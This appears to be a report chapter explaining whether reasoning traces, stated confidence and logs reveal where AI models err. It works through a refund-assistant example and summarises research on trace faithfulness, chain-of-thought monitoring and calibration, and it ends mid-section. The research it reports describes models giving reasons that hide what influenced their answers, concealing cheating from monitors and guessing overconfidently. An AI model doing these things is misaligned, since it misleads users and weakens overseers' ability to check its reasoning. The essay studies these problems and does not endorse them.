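A wrong exchange rate in a refund trace explains the wrong amount only if the trace is faithful to how the model produced that amount. Even a trace that reads well can mislead. One way is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. For example, an assistant might estimate a refund and then write a currency conversion to match, and a clerk reading the trace would wrongly blame the conversion.

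A trace can also support a computation that its words don't describe. A model runs its network again for every token it writes, so a longer trace gives it more computation even if the words are irrelevant. The assistant might restate the booking and say it should check the policy, while the network works out the amount on some other basis.

The trace may also leave out what produced the answer. Suppose the assistant underpays whenever a child is on the booking. Its trace might include the fare, the fee and both currencies but not the child, and the clerk would have no reason to test other bookings with children.

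If a clerk never misreads a trace and each conversion mistake really caused the wrong amount, three such mistakes favour A by 64 to 1. But an assistant that guesses the amount first has to make its calculation come to $371, and the exchange rate is a convenient number to adjust because few readers know what it should be. If the assistant did this for half of its wrong refunds, the mistake would be in the conversion 62.5% of the time under B instead of 25%, and the odds after three traces would be only about 4 to 1. If it did this every time, the three traces would not favour A over B.

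### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what produced an answer, so early tests introduced a known influence and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and nudged them towards wrong answers, either by suggesting an answer in the question or by making (A) the right option in every worked example. Accuracy on 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the nudge.

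Chen, Benton and colleagues tried the same idea on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added one of six kinds of hint to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

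These models are now old, and the test works less well on newer ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such hints rarely change current models' answers, which leaves researchers few cases to examine. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

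A hint test is also narrow, because it shows only whether a trace omits something the researchers planted. The refund customer doesn't know what their trace omits, and wants to know whether the rest of it is useful.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues ask whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, which is closer to what a user needs to know. The explanation should help if it describes how the model really decides.

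In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same data who differs in one or two features, such as age or cholesterol. They give another model, the predictor, both descriptions and the first model's answer about the first patient. The predictor predicts the first model's answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers for the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

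The researchers measure the benefit as a share of the errors that the explanation could have removed. They call this the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which means the predictor makes 30% fewer errors with the explanation. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse. Going from 90% to 93% is also a gain of 30%, so explanations don't score lower just because the predictor was already doing well without them.

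The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven collections on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas in traffic. Five models served as predictors.

Every model's explanations improved predictions, removing 11 to 37% of the errors and raising plain accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. This is good evidence that stated reasoning carries information about how a model decides, but even the best explanations left nearly two-thirds of the prediction errors.

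Some of those errors were unavoidable because the models' answers vary from run to run. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to find the highest gain any predictor could reach, which was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved about 35% each. Run-to-run variation therefore explains about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

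Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9% for the commercial models.

In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under the same principle the car would continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, while the stated principle explains only the first. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, though it is less likely to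 have produced the same pattern in two models.

The first answer alone could not have revealed the problem, because both principles lead to the same choice there. A refund trace with a wrong exchange rate may also look complete until someone tries a second booking. An office manager can use the trace to make predictions. If the currency conversion is at fault, the assistant should get a similar trip right when the customer pays in one currency, and should still make mistakes when the trip has two currencies but no child. If such predictions hold for several bookings, the trace was a good guide, regardless of what happened inside the model.

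Mayne and colleagues also asked whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations worked nearly as well:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
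| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers stress that models in every family did better with their own explanations, and take this as evidence of self-knowledge. The difference is too consistent to be chance. But a model with no inside view could provide about nine-tenths of the gain, presumably because capable models weigh the facts of a case in similar ways. This is a problem for anyone looking for a fault, because most of what an assistant's explanations convey may be general. If only this assistant underpays refunds on bookings with children, a sensible account of how refunds work won't reveal it.

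There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to the refund customer. The predictors were models, and people may get less out of the same text. Levy and colleagues' readers, for instance, did little better than chance at identifying which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. The questions all had two possible answers, and the gain ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Because the new cases were close variants of the old ones, the study shows how well an explanation works for cases similar to the original. The results therefore apply better to explanation A, which concerns a narrow set of bookings, than to explanation B, which concerns all of them.

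Some researchers doubt that any test of this kind can establish faithfulness. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has no access to the process behind its answers, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. They also argue that tests which alter the input are hard to interpret, since even removing a comma can change what a model does. Mayne and colleagues' design meets part of this criticism, because their variants were real cases that differed in meaningful ways, and random sensitivity to wording would make explanations look less useful. The claim that models lack access to their own process fits the small advantage of a model's own explanations fairly well, but it can't explain why there was any advantage.

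Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is right about using one to decide whether to pay a refund, but too strict about using one to choose five more bookings to test, since a false lead there would waste little effort.

### Right answers with invalid steps

A trace can contain bad reasoning even if the answer is right. Few traces can be checked mechanically, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. One problem is to calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees and their organs. A valid trace has to define each quantity before using it, calculate it from the right earlier quantities, get the arithmetic right and end with the requested quantity.

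The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2 on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. On problems like these, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid traces. Some of these answers may have been right by chance, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

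More than half of the invalid traces contained no error of form or arithmetic. Their only fault was using the wrong quantities in a calculation, which still gives the right answer if the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one. A refund trace could have the same fault. Suppose a customer paid the baggage fee a week after the fare, and the assistant converts both at the exchange rate for the earlier day. If the rate didn't change that week, the arithmetic and the refund are both correct, but the same mistake could give another customer the wrong refund if the rate had changed between their payments.

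Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models, some on traces with about a tenth of the text scrambled and others on traces from unrelated problems. None of these models produced a valid trace.

| Traces used in training | Right answers, up to 15 operations | Right answers, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 58.0% |
| About a tenth scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |

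These results bear on the main reason to expect traces to be informative, which the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains. Within a transformer, information passes from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the lower layers only through the tokens the model writes. A calculation too long for one pass through the network must therefore go through the text, where people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended further work on reading traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, while accepting that some would go undetected.

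The argument gives good reason to think that a model needs its trace for long calculations. But the trace may still be wrong, and its words may not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. On long problems, the models with unrelated traces did no better than about chance, so a relevant trace clearly mattered. Yet a partly scrambled trace worked as well as a valid one.

This result shows only what is possible, and it comes from very small models that the researchers trained to write broken traces. A large model trained on ordinary writing is probably less likely to use words in odd ways. Puduppully and colleagues also say that they didn't measure faithfulness. An invalid trace may accurately record that the model used the wrong quantity, and that would be the most useful kind of trace for the refund customer.

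The argument from necessity also covers only calculations too long to do in one pass, and this second gap matters more for refunds. Even the models trained on unrelated traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, so they can't have needed a relevant trace for those. A refund may take no more steps than that, and current models can do far more without writing anything down.

### When models write less down

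OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and limitations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability here means how well a monitor, usually a second model, can work out what the first one did.

OpenAI used three kinds of test. In the first, it changed something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the change had influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor had to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem. In the third, it had to detect whether the output had a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. The first two are close to what the refund customer wants to know.

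When the monitor could see only the trace, it did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra writes shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, and often leaves out evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap closed on several tests but remained on others. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave seemingly independent reasons for them. The hint tests found the same omission in 2023.

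Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion in its final answers to those same questions more often than its predecessor did. A monitor given only answers and actions also did better on Astra across the tests overall, though OpenAI attributes part of this to flaws in the tests. A customer may therefore sometimes learn more by reading the answer closely than by reading the trace.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without a reasoning trace. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It also found Astra's traces generally understandable, but more compressed than before and with more unclear phrases.

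Refunds are different from competition problems, but a clerk can work out a refund in well under half an hour. If an assistant built on such a model doesn't need to write the calculation down, any calculation in its trace is optional, and the argument from necessity doesn't show that the calculation produced the amount. OpenAI doesn't plan to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning, but a model can write very little even when reasoning is on.

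News reports tied the change to Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, describes a "looped" transformer, in which a token goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything, allowing more computation between one word and the next. The technique can also save a lot of computing power, and several experts feared that other companies would copy it and take it further.

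*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed that Astra uses a looped design. According to Kahn, however, OpenAI's researchers replied that they had restricted looping so that the reasoning would stay legible, which implies that Astra does use it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of computation in its current leading models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

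If Pachocki's figure is right, the design probably isn't the main cause. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading traces. Better initial training has made models much more capable without any written reasoning. Models are also getting better at steering their own reasoning. And reasoning now mixes with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise.

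That last reason matters because OpenAI tries to keep traces faithful by rewarding results and avoiding training on the content of the trace, so that the model gains nothing from making its reasoning look good. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the trace of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the trace, and only secondarily to prevent copying. If customers could read every trace, a company would have reasons to train away embarrassing or confusing passages, which might make the traces more pleasant to read but less faithful.

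Developers other than OpenAI have also seen a decline. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, although the more powerful models do better. Google DeepMind has described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but says the trace is still legible and informative.

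Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Pachocki's proposed remedies, which are to extend the monitoring of traces, combine it with readings from inside the network, or get models to write down more of their reasoning. Writing more would help only if the extra text reflected what the model was doing.

### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman set out five conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on traces to oversee a model. For each, they proposed something developers should report. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and gave all three the same marks.

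| Condition | What developers should report | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access for qualified outsiders to raw traces and relevant details of the design | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It reflects the actual computation | Results from a range of faithfulness tests | Partial |
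| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Partial |
| The trace adds something to watching actions alone | How much better the monitor does with the trace | Full |

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so if an early one fails, the later ones don't matter. An empty refund trace can't be faithful, and an unfaithful one won't help even a careful clerk. Davies and Bearman wrote the last two conditions with dangerous behaviour in mind, but both also apply to refunds. The clerk has to notice the mistake, and reading the trace has to be better than recalculating the amount.

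Davies and Bearman recommend several tests of faithfulness because no single one detects every fault. Hint tests can show that a trace omits something that influenced the answer. To find out whether the model uses what it writes, researchers can alter the trace and see whether performance drops. Rewording a trace without changing its meaning can show whether the exact words affected the answer in ways a reader wouldn't see, including through deliberate concealment. OpenAI found no sign of such concealment in Astra's ordinary-looking text. Davies and Bearman also point to Mayne and colleagues' work as a way for outsiders to compare models.

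A mark of "partial" typically means a company covered only one area or method, published the result in a research paper rather than a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. The two researchers assigned the marks using their judgment. Even with full disclosure, outsiders couldn't check most of the figures, because the companies run their own tests on traces that few others can see. The companies also define their measures differently, so a customer can't use those measures to rank one company's traces against another's.

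A good score for a model also wouldn't settle how far to trust its traces on refunds, given how much the gain from explanations varied between diabetes and moral dilemmas. The airline is in a better position to find out. It could take old bookings, change one or two details, and have clerks predict what the assistant will pay. The clerks would see the trace of the original refund for only half of the bookings.

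## Can stated confidence show where a model is unreliable?

A customer who can't see the assistant's reasoning, or can't rely on it, can still ask the assistant how sure it is. If the assistant reported 99% confidence for most refunds and 50% for those in two currencies, the customer would know which ones to check without learning why they go wrong.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Any user can request a percentage along with the answer or a rating of the answer afterwards.

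Token probabilities also show how strongly the model favoured the answer it gave. Customers don't see these figures, and developers often can't get them either. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) obtained no usable ones from OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They also point out that when a model reasons before answering, once its reasoning contains "the answer should be C", it will almost certainly write C next, so a high probability is little evidence that C is right.

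Another check is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. A chatbot user can do this by opening new chats, and the airline can do it in a test system, but the refund customer cannot, because they can cancel a trip only once.

Like any rerun, this can miss a fault that produces the same wrong refund every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions, then repeated each question three times. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three repeats gave the same wrong answer. The same happened on two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage separated right answers from wrong ones much better than repeating the questions did.

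### Why good calibration is not enough

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

AUROC is the usual measure of discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

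The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Researchers like it because a model can't expect to improve its score by stating a confidence other than its true chance of being right.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first gives 80% confidence for every answer. The second gives 95% confidence for 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are right.

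| | Always says 80% | Says 95% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, because each stated confidence matches the success rate of the answers given with it. But the first model's confidence can't be used to identify its errors, because it is the same for every answer, right or wrong. That model's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

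For the second model, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 16 = 1,216 pairs. Another 368 pairs are ties, and counting each as half gives (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875. A user with time to check 20 answers would find 16 of the 20 errors by checking those marked 20%. With the first model, the user would have to choose at random and would find four errors on average.

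### Confidence has to fall in the right place

The refund assistant's stated confidence helps customers spot likely errors only if it is lower for the kind of booking that goes wrong. Under explanation A, half of the two-currency bookings fail, so 99% of all refunds are right. An assistant that states 99% confidence for every booking is perfectly calibrated, but customers can't tell which refunds are more likely to be wrong. If it instead states 50% for two-currency bookings and 100% for the rest, it is still perfectly calibrated, and customers can see that only the two-currency refunds are unreliable.

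Their Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.005. Both look excellent because the assistant is nearly always right, so a customer who saw only the published score could easily miss the difference. The difference is clear in their AUROC values, which are 0.5 and 0.995.

Under explanation B, every booking has the same 1% risk, so a well-calibrated assistant would state 99% confidence each time. But an assistant with a currency fault might do the same if nothing in its processing detects the fault. A drop in confidence is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose an assistant with the fault has a 50% chance of showing a drop on two-currency bookings, and an assistant without it has a 10% chance, perhaps because such bookings look unusual. Seeing a drop would then favour explanation A by 5 to 1, while seeing none would favour B by only 1.8 to 1.

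Looking for a drop in confidence also takes little work. The office manager who suspected fifty features needed 250 tests, each with a correct refund to compare against. To compare confidence, the manager only has to describe bookings that differ in one feature and ask how sure the assistant would be of each refund. If confidence falls on bookings with a second currency, the manager can run the five real tests on that feature. If confidence falls on bookings with children but the real problem is currencies, the manager wastes five tests.

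### How well models do it

Michael and colleagues' LifeEval is the clearest test of whether confidence falls on harder cases. The researchers told 11 models a person's sex and current age, asked them to predict the person's age at death, and asked how likely the prediction was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. Narrowing the margin makes a question harder.

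With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true chance of 92.0%. People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence follows difficulty only loosely and so stays too close to the middle. Across all six of the study's question sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

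On LifeEval, the five reasoning models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with their true chance of success, against 0.48 for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the worst case, averaged 79.8% confidence with a true chance of 53.0%, and its confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the results suggest that a drop in stated confidence from 97% to 85% between two kinds of booking may be worth investigating even if neither number is accurate. LifeEval is an easy test in one respect, though, because the question states the margin, which indicates how hard it is: a one-year margin is harder than a 20-year one. A request for a booking in two currencies doesn't indicate that the assistant will use the wrong exchange rate.

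ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question took the same test.

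The last column below gives the Brier score each would have got if its stated confidence had always equalled its overall accuracy, like the model whose stated confidence is always 80%. This column isn't from the study.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
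| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. By their own measure the evidence is thin, since it ties with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and both scores varied more than that between runs. The last column supports them better. Claude got more questions wrong but reached the same score, so its confidence must have done more to show which ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done as well by repeating a single number, and Flash-Lite would have done much better.

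A quarter of these questions were designed to have unknowable answers, and a model can identify such questions without any information about its own faults. This makes the test easier than one in which the model gets ordinary-looking questions wrong. All the models in the table also have successors.

Meyer and colleagues tested more recent models and got better results. When the models stated a confidence along with each answer, AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. They also depended on careful marking, since the original answer key had several correct answers marked as wrong, and these marking errors look just like overconfidence.

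Stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again in different words, for example by requesting the chance that it was wrong. The rewording moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A customer who checks every refund below 80% would therefore check different refunds depending on how they worded the question.

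Small models do much worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a single graphics card, and varied the prompt in five ways. On a hard test with ten options per question, the five main models were right 16 to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable confidence figure on three of the five tests. These results are a reason for caution about cheap models that companies run themselves, but they are little evidence about the largest models.

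Even if a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy on trivia, it may not do so on tasks like handling refunds. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence on airline tasks, most models' answers were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### What the model registers but does not report

A model may contain better information about its chances of answering correctly than it reports. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in models with 7 to 8 billion weights from three open-weight families. At each step, a model's internal values form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They looked for one direction in that space that tracks how likely the model is to answer correctly, and another that tracks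 how much confidence it states.

To find the accuracy direction, they had the model attempt each question 50 times and fitted a weighted sum of its internal values to the share of right answers. In one Qwen model, this sum correlated with actual success at 0.80, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. They found the confidence direction the same way, using prompts that asked only for a rating.

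The two directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. So the model made little use of the best internal sign of whether it would be right when it stated its confidence.

The relationship got worse when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Using a slightly different method, the researchers measured a similarity as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to give a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination". But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model rates an answer it has already worked out.

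Miao and Ungar then built a correction. For each question, it reads the accuracy signal and takes that as the confidence the model ought to state. It then adds a suitable amount of the confidence direction to the model's internal values, which pushes the stated figure up or down to match. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell in all three models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
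| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

This is encouraging, but the refund customer can't do it because it requires access to the model's internal values. The researchers also averaged 50 ratings for each question, and they leave open whether larger models work the same way. Somebody also has to fit the accuracy signal to questions with known answers. If those questions don't include an edge case such as two-currency bookings, the signal may not register the fault.

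Retraining could put the hidden information into the model's stated confidence, where any user could read it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, while a signal read from its internal values reached 0.837. Cacioli first trained the model only on questions it usually got right, so almost every example carried high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. A second attempt included the questions it got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774.

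After the training, the model almost always stated its confidence as either 95% or 5%. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Neither figure is accurate, but a user could treat 5% as a warning. The training also lowered the model's accuracy, by 7.5 percentage points on trivia. The successful version was not part of the original plan, so the result needs to be replicated.

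Rewarding a model for good calibration may not make its confidence better at flagging errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers had a stated confidence below 50%. Because a model trained this way learns only from the confidence figures it tries, it kept using a few high ones. When the trained model moved from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its success rate dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%. Showing the model examples across the whole range of confidence before this training improved both calibration error and AUROC.

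### Answering or declining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this on hard factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and gives the share on which it guessed wrong when it could have declined.

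Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from 28 October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, give these rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for Carbon at medium effort. It lists no rate for Claude Fable 5.2, only 79% right answers and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% must have been wrong. That makes the rate roughly 57%, or 12 of the 21% it didn't get right.

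About 13% of the answers Fable chose to give were wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon at high effort, so Fable's 57% rate is not the share of its answers that were wrong. Fable also gave more right answers, 79 per hundred questions against Carbon's 58. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

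A model that knows little can also have a low rate. A model that declined every question would score zero, and the third-lowest rate on the page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Still, the rate shows how a model responds when it lacks an answer, which accuracy doesn't. In that situation, Argon nearly always signals the gap by declining or answering only in part, while GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

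### Do tests teach models to guess?

Models may guess often because most tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would make some errors even if their training text had no errors. Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether one is valid, so a model that can't tell true statements from false ones on a subject will also produce false ones. A model could avoid this by always saying "I don't know", but that earns no credit on ordinary tests.

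Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions can expect ten points by guessing and none by declining to answer. Developers who train for the highest score will therefore get models that guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *AA-Omniscience* that such tests reinforce overconfidence, and they designed the benchmark used for the firm's figures to penalise wrong answers.

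The size of the penalty determines when guessing raises a model's score on average. If a wrong answer loses one point, as in the firm's net score, guessing helps whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. For guessing to help only above 90%, a wrong answer must lose nine points. Kalai and colleagues recommend including such a threshold in a test's instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

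One reply to this argument is that guessing is sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that an attempt that might fail can be worthwhile, for instance when someone is coding a new feature, because running the code will usually show whether it works. No single penalty suits both that programmer and the refund customer.

Tests may also not be the only reason models sound confident. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, training on people's ratings will teach models to sound confident. Changing the tests would not remove that effect. The experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests that a better scoring rule may not be enough by itself, since a model that rarely states low confidence gets little chance to learn when to do so.

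The recent figures show that developers can reduce guessing, whatever its main cause. In late 2025, The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 4% for Gemini 4 Argon a year later. The benchmark changed in between, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the change in questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Fable's first place in the net score also shows that a one-point penalty doesn't by itself put cautious models on top.

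### How people read expressions of doubt

Even a reliable signal helps only if users notice it and interpret it correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those same answers. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

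The researchers then changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the model's internal confidence contained some useful information that its ordinary wording had left out. The models in these experiments are now old, but a newer model could still write a fluent paragraph about a $371 refund without showing that its internal confidence is low.

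The wording of a hedge also matters. In a 2024 study called *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved by accepting fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

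A hedge helps in this way only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If the airline put "I'm not sure, but..." before every refund, customers would trust all of them a little less and still wouldn't know which to check. With a more specific hedge, such as "I'm not sure which day's exchange rate applies to the baggage fee", the customer would know what to check on this booking and which other bookings might have the same problem.

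## What can logs of inputs, outputs and actions reveal?

A log records what went into a model, what came out and what it did in between. The refund customer sees one wrong payment, but the airline may have logs of thousands of refunds and can look for what the wrong ones have in common.

### What a useful log holds

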